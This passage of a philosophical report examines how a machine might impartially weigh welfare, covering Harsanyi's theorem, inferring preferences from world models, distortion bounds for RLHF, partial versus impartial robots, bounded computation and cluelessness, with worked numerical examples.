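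The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Greaves accepts this criticism, and the gap is large for the care robot because all three columns of totals above are weighted sums. Calling the nurse, going to Ben and going to Ada are all consistent with Harsanyi's premises.

Sen objected instead that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures how a person's prospects compare under risk, and the theorem does not show that it measures welfare. Suppose one plan gives Ada 100 units of welfare and Ben 0, and another gives them 36 each. The first has the higher total, 100 against 72. But if each person's utility for gambles is the square root of their welfare, because both dislike risk, the sums of utility are 10 + 0 = 10 and 6 + 6 = 12. Harsanyi's sum, with equal weights, then favours the second plan. On Sen's view, Harsanyi has therefore defended a rule that gives priority to the badly off, not utilitarianism,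 which would favour the plan with more total welfare.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "welfare" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but they had not settled what made one improvement exactly twice as large as another. On this view, Harsanyi was free to settle it with gambles, so his dispute with Sen is about words. This may well be right, but a programmer still has to choose which numbers to add, and the two choices lead to different plans for Ada and Ben.

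The premises are also open to doubt. If two equally sick patients, Ada and Ben, need the only dose of a medicine, and it is equally good overall for either to get it, the first premise implies that tossing a coin is no better than simply giving the dose to Ada. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer because it gives Ben a chance. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that if unfairness harms Ben, for instance by making him resentful, the outcomes should include that harm. This answer fails if unfairness is bad even when it harms nobody.

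### Inferring preferences from a physical description

Harsanyi's theorem starts with a known set of people and their preferences. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld (2015) asked how a machine could work out both from a physical description of the world. His model world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that each have one of a finite number of states and update together in steps according to a fixed rule. The description contains only patterns of cells, not people. He calls the pattern on any finite set of cells a structure.

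Oesterheld treats a structure's preferences as a hypothesis about why the structure exists. A utility function u assigns a number to each possible history of the world. To judge whether a structure has the goal u, he imagines that a roughly rational agent with that goal chose the structure, and applies Bayes' theorem:

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

P(structure | u) is high if the structure is unusually good at promoting the goal u. P(u) is higher for simpler goals, which prevents the machine from explaining a stone as something that wants to be exactly where it is.

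For example, using invented numbers, suppose a thermostat either wants the room warm, with a prior probability of 0.1, or wants nothing, with a prior probability of 0.9. An agent that wanted a warm room would choose the thermostat's structure with probability 0.2, and an agent with no goal would choose it with probability 0.001. The probability that the thermostat wants a warm room is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0009), or about 96%.

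The welfare of a structure is the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by these probabilities. The machine then adds up the welfare of every structure at every moment in history:

total welfare = Σ over times Σ over structures Σ over u of P(u | structure) × u(history)

The formula counts everything to the extent that it appears to have goals, so it doesn't require a list of who counts. But it counts many things more than once. Ada and Ada without her left shoe are separate structures, and the formula includes both in the sum. It also adds Ada again at every time step, so the number of steps in a second affects the weight of a second of her life.

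The computation would be enormous even for a toy world. A grid of 10 by 10 cells contains 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 non-empty sets of cells, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the machine has to consider a structure on each of them at each step. Oesterheld also suggests using Ray Solomonoff's measure of simplicity, which no program can calculate exactly, and he acknowledges that this makes the formula incomputable in theory as well as in practice. Applying the formula to the real world would also require information about every particle. A programmer could make it computable by using a finite world, a finite list of possible goals and a cruder measure of simplicity, but the number of structures would still double with every extra cell.

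The formula also doesn't specify a common unit of welfare. As Oesterheld notes, u and 2u describe the same preferences, but 2u counts twice as much in the sum. He sets the problem aside, hoping that applying the same procedure to every structure will be fair enough.

In an essay for the website Reducing Suffering, Oesterheld chooses preferences because he thinks nobody can define pleasure for arbitrary agents except in terms of preferences. He also argues that using preferences avoids a common objection to giving machines a moral theory, that the machine would follow it to some result nobody wants. A machine that satisfies preferences wouldn't bring about such a result. This reply works when people agree but is weaker when a majority wants something cruel, which is why Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy or malice from his sum.

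### How much welfare pairwise choices can hide

Developers of language models collect much simpler data than Oesterheld's formula requires. They show people two answers to the same question and record which one each person prefers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a program uses these choices to score every answer, as if one typical person had made all the choices, and then trains the model to produce high-scoring answers.

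*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average welfare an alignment method can lose when people differ. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average welfare the model could have achieved to the average welfare it does achieve. A distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half of the achievable average welfare.

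They assume that each answer gives each person a welfare between 0 and 1, and that people choose at random but favour the answer that is better for them. Someone picks answer x over answer y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), where u is that person's welfare and β says how reliably choices follow it. They also assume unlimited data, but only one comparison from each person. No method can then guarantee a distortion below

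(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. The table gives the bound for four values of β.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Share of achievable welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

More reliable choices make the problem worse because random mistakes carry information about the strength of preferences. If people often pick an answer they like slightly less but rarely one they like much less, we can infer how much they care from how often they pick each. When β is high, choices are so reliable that even fairly weak preferences produce almost the same choices as strong ones.

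The proof uses a population whose choices don't reveal which answer is best. Take β = 5 and 10,000 people. One special answer is worth 1 to 247 of them and nothing to the rest. Every other answer is worth 0.01 to the remaining 9,753 and nothing to the 247. The 247 nearly always pick the special answer, and the rest pick against it slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel out, so every answer wins half of its comparisons with each other answer. The special answer has a total welfare of 247, against about 98 for each of the others. With 100 possible answers, a method that has only these comparisons can only guess, and it will miss the special answer 99% of the time.

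A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches this bound exactly. It looks for a lottery over answers that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other lottery the model could use, including the one with the most welfare. Because the chance of winning a comparison is tied to differences in welfare, a lottery that meets this condition can't have far less welfare than the best one.

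RLHF does worse. If training can change the model freely, RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β and at most the square of the bound above. But developers usually keep the model close to its original behaviour, and then the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues give an example with three answers, A, B and C. Most people like C best, get a little from A and get nothing from B, which only a tiny minority likes. Nearly all the comparisons in the data involve C. Because of the minority, B loses to C slightly less often than A does, so B gets a higher score than A. If the original model almost never gives C, training can only move it between A and B, and it moves towards B.

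*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces this exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model gives. If the two match, a version of RLHF with capped scores has distortion within a constant factor of the best possible. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by collecting comparisons of answers the model is likely to produce, but the loss in the table remains.

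These are worst cases, and distortion may be lower in real populations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees as a measure of welfare and simulated one comparison for each person. Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst, so this group got about 78% of the welfare that its best single lottery would have given it. A method that can serve different coffees to different groups reduced the distortion to 1.08, which raised that share to about 93%.

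All these results assume that a common scale of welfare exists and concern only how well choices reveal it. In the model, the scale from 0 to 1 and β are the same for everyone. If Ben is more decisive than Ada but cares no more than she does, a system that assumes the same β for both will conclude that he cares more.

People may also misreport what they want once they know how a system uses their answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes "random dictatorship" as its main example of a method that gives nobody a reason to lie. The system picks one person at random and follows that person's stated preferences. In the care home, a robot using this method would never call the nurse, because nobody ranks that option first.

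### Equal interests and unequal beings

A decision rule can count equal amounts of welfare equally without giving every being equal weight. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued since the 1970s that an animal's pain counts as much as a similar human pain, but he doesn't conclude that a mouse's life matters as much as a person's. A mouse may have much less welfare to gain or lose than a person.

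Estimates of how much welfare animals are capable of, compared with humans, are very uncertain. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated the gap between various animals' best and worst states, relative to the same gap in humans. Its median for chickens was 0.332, with a 90% range from 0.002 to 0.869. At the median, about three chickens have as much at stake as one person, while at the bottom of the range it would take 500. A welfare-maximising machine managing a farm would make very different decisions depending on which figure its programmers chose, and neither figure would violate impartiality.

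Oesterheld prefers a continuous scale, on which humans have stronger preferences than mice, and mice have stronger ones than bacteria. He argues that any sharp threshold, such as personhood, gives two nearly identical creatures very different moral standing. But a continuous scale lets large numbers of simple beings dominate the sum. A human body contains roughly 38 trillion bacteria. If each bacterium in Ada's body counted a trillionth as much as she does, together they would outweigh her 38 to 1. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents might dominate his formula, and that this is hard to check because the formula is incomputable.

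Artificial minds raise the same difficulty. Burton and colleagues reported in 2017 that leading researchers were clear that robots have no moral standing, though they could imagine this changing. In 2024 Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* for a realistic possibility that some AI systems would soon be conscious or have interests. A machine that maximises expected welfare can't ignore even a small probability of this. If there is a 1% chance that a program has as much welfare at stake as a person, a million running copies count as much as 10,000 people.

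Critics see this as a reason to reject the calculation, because anyone with enough servers could run enough copies to outweigh a city. Defenders can answer that if the copies really have welfare, ignoring them would be like ignoring people because there are a lot of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* notes a related tension between weighting each side of a moral disagreement by its power and weighting it by its numbers. With copying, a side can use its power to increase its numbers. Copying also raises the question of whether a larger population is better in itself. Summing welfare implies that it is whenever the extra lives have positive welfare.

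### May a machine favour its owner?

Driverless cars made this question familiar. In 2015 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States, published in *Science* in 2016. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

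People were less willing to ride in cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives. They wanted others to buy these cars, but preferred a car for themselves that protected its passengers. They also disliked the idea of the government requiring cars to make this sacrifice. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the law could cause deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

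The surveys measured what people said about imaginary crashes whose outcomes were certain, and real cars rarely face a choice between two known sets of victims. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published the *Moral Machine* experiment, which used the same kind of dilemma on a much larger scale and collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Participants tended to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. But the experiment forced them to choose, and Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in 2020 that when people could also choose to treat the potential victims equally, most of them did. A German law of 2021 likewise forbids driverless cars from weighing lives by personal characteristics when they can't avoid endangering someone.

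People who defend partiality often start with personal relationships. Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he first has to check that morality permits him to save her, Williams wrote, he has "one thought too many". This argument doesn't transfer easily to a machine, because the care robot is not Ada's spouse or friend and so betrays no such relationship by treating her like anyone else.

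A better argument for partial machines is that they resemble lawyers and doctors, who put their own clients or patients first because of their role. Ada tells the robot things about her health, lets it into her room at night and depends on it when she can't move. She could hardly trust it if it might abandon her whenever a stranger's need was slightly greater. A partialist can also limit the favouritism. Samuel Scheffler proposed in 1982 that people may give their own interests extra but not unlimited weight. A robot with a similar allowance for its owner could fetch Ada's tea before Ben's and still leave her to stop Ben from choking.

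Impartialists can accept much of this. William Godwin asked in 1793 what magic in the pronoun "my" could justify favouring one's own family. Later consequentialists defended favouritism as a way of dividing up work. Frank Jackson compared it in 1991 to controlling a crowd at a football match, where the police may do better if each squad looks after its own section than if everyone runs to wherever help seems most needed. On this view, Ada's robot should usually put her first, because it knows her needs and someone else is looking after Ben. The extra weight on her welfare is a means to more total welfare, and it should disappear when Ben has nobody to look after him.

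Impartialists can also show that machines that favour their owners may leave those owners worse off. Suppose Ada and Ben are patients who share a nurse, and each has a robot that can interrupt the nurse with a minor request. An interruption raises the owner's welfare by 2 and lowers the other patient's by 3 through delays. A robot that gives its owner's welfare triple weight calculates 3 × 2 − 3 = 3 and interrupts. If both robots do this, Ada and Ben each end up with 2 − 3 = −1. Two impartial robots would calculate 2 − 3 = −1 and leave the nurse alone, so both patients would stay at 0. Derek Parfit made this point in 1984 about partial moralities in general.

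A partialist can reply that Ada and Ben should agree to limit their robots, as drivers agree to obey traffic lights, and that each robot could keep to the agreement while still putting its owner first. That would solve the problem for Ada and Ben, but it would do less for a third patient who can't afford a robot, since neither owner needs anything from her in return. An impartial robot would count her welfare without any such agreement.

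## Can a finite agent weigh the effects on everyone?

To count everyone's welfare, an agent has to trace how each option affects everyone, including people far away and in the future. Critics therefore object that only an agent that knew almost everything could follow the welfare rule. Della Foresta answered that a machine can use the same shortcuts as people, such as choosing whatever most benefits the local community and heavily discounting distant effects.

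### Does a local focus give up impartiality?

That depends on why the machine favours what is near. Favouring Ada can be a way to increase total welfare, as in the comparison with police at a football match. Jackson (1991) makes that comparison in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, and also argues that people can better predict how their actions will affect those they know. A robot that favours Ada for these reasons still gives everyone equal weight in the sum, unlike one whose programmer gave her extra weight.

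The same distinction applies to time. Discounting means multiplying later welfare by a factor below 1 for each step of delay. At 0.9 a year, welfare in 20 years counts for 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its full value. Suppose a floor sealant would spare one resident a week of illness now but give eight residents a week of the same illness in 20 years. The discounted harm is 8 × 0.1216 ≈ 0.97 weeks, which is less than the one week spared, so the robot uses the sealant. An impartial sum would count the later harm as eight full weeks, and the robot would not use it.

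Giving later effects less weight is sometimes legitimate. If the care home has a 10% chance of closing each year, and closure would prevent the illness, then the chance that anyone falls ill in 20 years is also about 12%. But this number is a probability, and it applies only to effects that closure would prevent, so it wouldn't apply if the sealant leaked into the town's drinking water. It also doesn't justify discounting welfare merely because it comes later, which the economist Frank Ramsey called "ethically indefensible" in 1928.

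Della Foresta's own motorway example counts against giving nearby people extra weight. A car that always protects its own passenger favours the most local community possible, and he concludes that outcomes are best only if every machine is impartial. He can therefore accept a local focus only as a means to the highest total welfare, counted impartially.

### Looking wider or looking further ahead

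Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, model the choice that limited computing power forces on an agent. They represent a situation as a graph, in which each node is a being whose welfare matters and each link joins two beings who directly influence each other. The breadth b is the number of nodes plus the number of links. The horizon H is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The agent has a computing budget B, and has to satisfy

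αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

The first term is the computation needed to describe the situation, and the second is the computation needed to simulate it. The constants α and β scale these terms, and p, which is at least 1, determines how steeply the required computation rises as the agent looks further ahead. If α, β and p are all 1 and the budget is 100, an agent that uses its whole budget has b(1 + H) = 100.

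| Breadth | Horizon if p = 1 | Horizon if p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 |

Links use up the budget quickly. Four people who all influence one another have six links between them, so b = 10 and the agent can look nine steps ahead when p = 1. Nine such people have 36 links, so b = 45 and the agent can look only one step ahead. With fourteen people, the description alone exceeds the budget. The real limits may be tighter, because this formula doesn't count the search through alternative plans.

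An agent can reduce the breadth of its calculation without leaving anyone out by grouping people and treating everyone in a group alike. A robot that sets one temperature for all the residents can count every resident's comfort, but it can't warm Ada's room while cooling Ben's.

### Whom should a moderator sanction?

Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the model with a small social network of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector", the only account through which polarisation can spread from the extremists to the moderates. Polarisation starts at 1 for each extremist, 0.6 for the connector and 0 for each moderate.

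A moderator can sanction accounts once, at the start. A sanction immediately sets an account's polarisation to 0.2 and cuts its influence to a tenth, but it also creates resentment, which starts at 1 and fades by 5% a step. At each step, an account's new polarisation is 0.9 times a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' polarisation, plus 0.2 times its resentment. Welfare falls with the average squared polarisation and, to a lesser extent, with the squared differences between linked accounts. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

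The table gives the total welfare that a planner would calculate. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Horizon | No sanctions | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A planner with a horizon of 2 sanctions the connector as well as the extremists, because this quickly stops polarisation from spreading. But the connector has links to everyone, so its resentment gradually affects the whole network. A planner with a horizon of 10 takes this into account and sanctions only the extremists, which is the best choice in the long run. Sanctioning the connector as well lowers long-run welfare by about 0.32.

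The rows for 2 and 10 add up welfare at two and ten moments, including the start. The formula in *Bounded Morality* requires one more moment in each row. Adding it changes the totals but not the choice in either row. With the same parameters, the order reverses once the planner counts seven moments.

Grouping can cause an error of the same size. If the planner puts the connector in a group with the extremists, it has to sanction all three or none, so it can't make the best choice however far ahead it looks. It loses nothing if it puts the extremists in one group, the moderates in another and keeps the connector separate. The next table applies the cost formula with p = 1 and an invented budget of 55, ignoring links inside a group.

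| How the planner groups the accounts | Breadth | Horizon | Accounts it sanctions | Long-run welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate accounts | 11 | 4 | Extremists and connector | −0.955 |
| Extremists; connector; moderates | 5 | 10 | Extremists only | −0.634 |
| Extremists with connector; moderates | 3 | 17 | Extremists and connector | −0.955 |

The most detailed description leads to the wrong choice because it uses up the budget the planner needs to look ahead. The middle one works, but the programmer has to know in advance that the connector needs its own group.

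The model makes the planner's task easier than it would be in practice. Kanwal and colleagues assume that the planner knows exactly what welfare consists in and how the network will respond. They also count only the computation needed to simulate a few groups, but give the planner predictions based on every individual. A real planner with a rough description would make rough predictions.

The discount factor matters too, since welfare seven steps ahead counts less than half as much as welfare now. If each step counted half as much as the one before, sanctioning the connector as well would be the best choice even with an unlimited horizon, at about −0.12 against −0.25. So whether the short-sighted planner makes a mistake depends partly on how much later welfare counts, and an impartial agent can't choose that for convenience.

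### An option that is never the best

The planner in that example knows what each sanction will do, but a doctor choosing a treatment usually has only probabilities. In a case from Jackson's 1991 paper, a doctor has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. The first will relieve the complaint but not completely cure it. One of the other two will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The table uses invented welfare numbers and gives each possibility a 50% chance.

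| Option | If the second drug is the cure | If the third drug is the cure | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Second drug | 10 | −1,000 | −495 |
| Third drug | −1,000 | 10 | −495 |

The first drug has by far the highest expected welfare, yet it isn't the best option in either column. A doctor who prescribes it knows that another drug would do more good. The expected form of the rule can therefore require an option that is certain to be wrong under the form that uses actual outcomes.

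### Cluelessness

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we know almost nothing about most of the effects of our actions. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out his argument. Actions that affect who will be born usually have enormous consequences that nobody can trace. Many of the most important actions are of this kind, and many trivial actions help to cause these important ones. The consequences we can foresee are therefore tiny compared with the rest.

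In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old woman across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, and they delay others. Some of those others will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is very likely to change which child they conceive. Everything that child goes on to do is partly a result of helping the woman.

Some consequentialists have replied that effects fade with time, like ripples on a pond. Greaves answers that the number of people whose existence depends on the action is likely to grow from one generation to the next. Another reply is that good and bad effects cancel out, but they do so only largely, not completely. Suppose an action has 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of welfare. On average, their total will be about 80 units away from zero. This is less than 1% of 10,000, but about eight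 times a foreseeable benefit of 10 units, and the total will be more than 10 units from zero about 91% of the time. With a million effects, the average distance is about 800 units.

The cancelling argument works better for expected welfare. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator's birth, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If the agent gives both stories the same probability, they cancel out, and the difference in expected welfare between the two actions depends only on the foreseeable benefit. Greaves calls these cases "simple cluelessness" and thinks they are no threat to the welfare rule.

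This reply relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and a careless version of it leads to contradictions. For example, the chance that an unknown book has a red cover is 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if they are ten colours including red. Greaves concedes that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle applies, but argues that we can't do without it. Doctors interpreting medical trials often start from probabilities of this kind. The two stories about the dictator are also much more alike than "red" and "not red", because they are identical except that the actions are exchanged.

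Weighing effects is harder when an agent has reasons to expect large later effects but those reasons conflict. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to protect children from malaria. Saving a child adds to the population, and the child may later have children. Lower child mortality also affects how many children other families have. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so the agent has no reason to give them equal weight. Greaves calls this "complex cluelessness". *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

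In reply to Lenman, Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though nobody can trace the effects of a single act. This argument justifies giving the robot a policy of treating infections promptly. It helps less with the bed nets, because the dispute there is about whether their overall effect tends to be good or bad.

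*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an online essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, gives a more philosophical reply. It argues that consequences matter even if nobody can track them, so our ignorance doesn't refute consequentialism as a theory of what matters. This may be right, but it doesn't help Della Foresta, who needs a rule that a machine can use to choose.

### When the probability is a range

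Suppose a machine can fund a project with a certain benefit of 10 units of welfare. The project will also have a large later effect, worth either +1,000 or −1,000. If p is the probability that the later effect is good, the project's expected welfare is

10 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p)

Doing nothing is worth 0. If the evidence supports only the claim that p is between 0.4 and 0.6, the project's expected welfare is between −190 and 210. The project is better than doing nothing if p is above 0.495 and worse if p is below that.

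Greaves describes a sceptic who holds that a rational agent settles on a single probability, after which the welfare rule applies as usual, and she allows that the sceptic may be right. This gives a machine an answer, but the project is worth 10 at p = 0.5 and −10 at p = 0.49. If the evidence doesn't favour either probability, two machines with the same data and values can make opposite choices because their programmers guessed differently.

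The alternative is to keep the whole range, which philosophers call using imprecise probabilities. The machine then needs a rule for choosing when the best action depends on which probabilities in the range it uses, and Greaves considers three such rules.

| Rule | When an option is permissible | Fund the project or do nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | No other option is better at every probability in the range | Both are permissible |
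| Restrictive | No other option is better at any probability in the range | Neither is permissible |
| Supervaluational | Definitely permissible if it is best at every probability, definitely not if it is best at none | Indeterminate |

Greaves's wording of the third rule repeats the liberal condition for "definitely permissible", but her discussion requires the version in the table. She thinks the third rule best explains why people find such choices so uncomfortable. None of the three rules determines which option the machine should take.

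Ranges can also make it harder to learn. Suppose a robot knows that 90% of patients tolerate a medicine. It then finds out whether Ada has a certain genetic marker, but does not know how common the marker is or how it relates to tolerance. If the robot allows for every possible relationship, the probability that Ada will tolerate the medicine could be anything from 0 to 1, whether she has the marker or not. *When Ignorance is Bliss* describes this effect, known as dilation. A robot that prepared for the worst case could do no better than toss a coin to predict Ada's reaction, whereas a robot that ignored the marker would be right 90% of the time.

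### Outcomes that nobody has listed

In the project example, the later effect is known to be either +1,000 or −1,000. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that we usually know less than this. DiGiovanni considers agents who can't think of many of the relevant outcomes and can describe others only roughly. "Medicine improves", for example, covers many possible futures that differ greatly in how well people's lives go. For these agents, the sum over s in the expected welfare formula is missing some terms, and others have no definite value.

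DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a summary of the series, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, an agent needs reason to expect that an ideal version of itself, able to add up all the consequences, would give that action a higher expected value.
2. If the agent's understanding of the consequences is too rough, it has no reason to expect the ideal agent's value for one action to be higher than, lower than or equal to the value for the other.
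3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is too rough in this way.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni adds that people can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion. A machine built only on the welfare rule has no other values to act on.

The third premise is the most open to challenge, because people seem to make ordinary decisions without a complete list of outcomes. DiGiovanni accepts that this is possible when we understand how an action works and have a record of success in similar situations. A robot that has to keep Ada safe overnight probably meets both conditions. He argues that we meet neither when we try to judge the effects on everyone who will ever live, and that people who have tried have repeatedly found new considerations that made an apparently good action look bad. The objection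 is therefore strongest against an impartial machine with no limit on whom it counts or how far ahead it looks.

A machine could also assign a value to the outcomes it can't describe. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that assigns each action a probability of leading to something inexplicable and makes a best guess at what such a surprise would be worth. Suppose a new medicine is worth 10 to Ada if nothing unexpected happens, and there is a 5% chance of a surprise worth v. The medicine's expected welfare is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05v, which is positive if v is above −190. A hospital with records of how earlier medicines turned out could make a sensible estimate of v. But if v could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000, the expected welfare could be anything from −40.5 to 59.5.

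Some critics reply that unknown effects cancel out, since we don't know whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that new information would upset this balance. If the robot discovers an unexpected side effect, it has some reason to think the medicine has others like it. Not knowing whether an effect is good or bad also doesn't show that both are equally likely, so this case lacks the exact symmetry of the old woman crossing the road.

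### Ways to choose without a single probability

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as possible, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It attracted 76 essays, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). The judges withheld an additional prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their verdict is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

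Elliott Thornley argues in his winning essay that an agent can rule out some options even if it keeps a range of probabilities. Suppose two projects each have a guaranteed benefit of 10. One makes the population larger, which later adds 1,000 to welfare if a larger population is good and subtracts 1,000 if it is bad. The other makes the population smaller and has the opposite later effect. Tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected welfare of 10, whatever the probability that a larger population is good. The coin toss is better than doing nothing at every probability in the range, so the agent can rule out doing nothing. This refutes the claim that an impartial agent can never prefer one option to another, if a coin toss counts as an option. But it depends on finding two projects whose uncertain effects are opposites. One judge also doubted that an agent should give much weight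 to an option merely because it is best at some probability, since the same option may be terrible at others.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed degrees of preference. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The project with a range from −190 to 210 has a midpoint of 10 and a half-width of 200, so its advantage over doing nothing is 10/200 = 0.05, a very slight preference. But if the lowest reasonable value of p is 0.38 instead of 0.4, the range becomes −230 to 210, the midpoint is −10, and doing nothing scores higher. One judge worried mainly that the ends of such ranges are too vague to support even degrees of preference.

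The other second-place essay defended "bracketing", which means basing a decision on the effects the agent isn't clueless about. In the version the essay supports, the agent considers each person separately and sets aside everyone for whom it can't tell which option is better. If the project clearly benefits Ada and the agent has no idea how it will affect any particular person in the future, the agent decides based on Ada's benefit. A clear effect on someone born in 200 years would count equally, so Ada gets no extra weight for being close. Bracketing may still give no answer in the bed net case. A judge thought bed nets probably benefit some people in the far future and harm others, and that we remain clueless about the balance.

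Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, considers a simpler restriction that counts only an action's short-term consequences, described in fairly general terms. This is close to Della Foresta's shortcut, but an effect can be uncertain and still matter to the choice. If the probability that the project's later effect is good lies between 0.3 and 0.45, the project's expected welfare lies between −390 and −90. The machine can't predict whether the effect will be good or bad, but it should still reject the project. Greaves therefore counts an effect as foreseeable if the agent has clear reason to think one action makes it more likely than another does.

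Foreseeable effects in this sense can be distant. A machine that buries toxic waste in drums that will rust through in 200 years can foresee harm to whoever drinks the water then. The same machine may have no idea whether Ben will get on with a new neighbour next week. If it discounts effects by distance, it will largely ignore the poisoned water and give nearly full weight to its guess about the neighbour.

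## Does the rule always give one consistent verdict?

A machine that largely ignores the poisoned water chooses badly, but it does choose. Della Foresta expects more than that, because he thinks a rule with only one value rules out moral conflict altogether. There are at least four things one could ask of a rule here:

1. There is always a permissible option.
2. No option is both obligatory and wrong, and no two incompatible options are both obligatory.
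3. The verdict stays the same if someone describes the same choice differently.
4. Agents who all follow the rule bring about the best result they could achieve together.

### A short list with fixed numbers

An option is permissible if no other option has a higher total, wrong if some other option does, and obligatory if its total is higher than all the others. With a finite list of totals, like the care robot's, at least one option is therefore always permissible, and no option is both obligatory and wrong. Two options also can't both be obligatory, because two totals can't each be higher than the other.

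When several options tie for the highest expected welfare, each is permissible and none is obligatory. If there is exactly a 90% chance that the nurse hears the call, calling her has an expected welfare of 4, the same as attending to Ben, and the robot may do either. Della Foresta wants a theory that returns "a morally obligatory action every time", which no maximising rule can do when there are ties. This hardly matters for a robot working alone, since it can toss a coin. But if two robots toss separate coins to decide which of two patients to help, they will go to the same patient half the time.

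### When every option is worse than another

Suppose a machine manages a charitable fund that would produce 100 units of welfare if spent today. The fund grows by 5% a year, and so does the welfare it can produce. Whatever year the machine chooses, the next would be better, so spending in any particular year is wrong. Never spending is also wrong, because it produces no welfare. A machine that compares spending this year with spending next year will wait every time and never spend the fund, which is the worst option.

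For this reason Gustafsson (2019), in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, requires only that some act be permissible when the number of possible acts is finite. An infinite set of acts is sometimes unproblematic. If the value of waiting n years were 100 − 100/n, the machine could wait 1,000 years, and no other wait would be more than 0.1 better. But the good that the growing fund could do has no upper limit. Whatever year the machine picks, waiting another 142 years would do about a thousand times as much good.

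A real computer can store only finitely many dates, so it will find a best one, but the result will depend on an arbitrary storage limit. For example, a program that stores years as four digits would spend the money in 9999. A sensible deadline has to come from outside the rule, and the deadline affects the verdict, as the planning horizon did for the social network moderator.

### Options that nobody can rank

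The argument from finite lists also assumes that every option has a number. Suppose the designers of the care robot know only that a point for Ben is worth between half as much and twice as much as a point for Ada.

| Option | Total if Ben's points count half | Total if they count double |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to Ada | 4 | −2 |
| Attend to Ben | 1.5 | 9 |
| Call the nurse | 3.5 | 8 |

No option beats another in both columns, so which options the robot may choose depends on how its designers wrote the rule. Under the version this report began with, a permissible option must be at least as good as every other, and none of the three is. Under Gustafsson's version, an option is permissible if no other option is better, so all three are permissible. The two versions are equivalent when every option has a fixed number, so a programmer could easily use one in place of the other without noticing.

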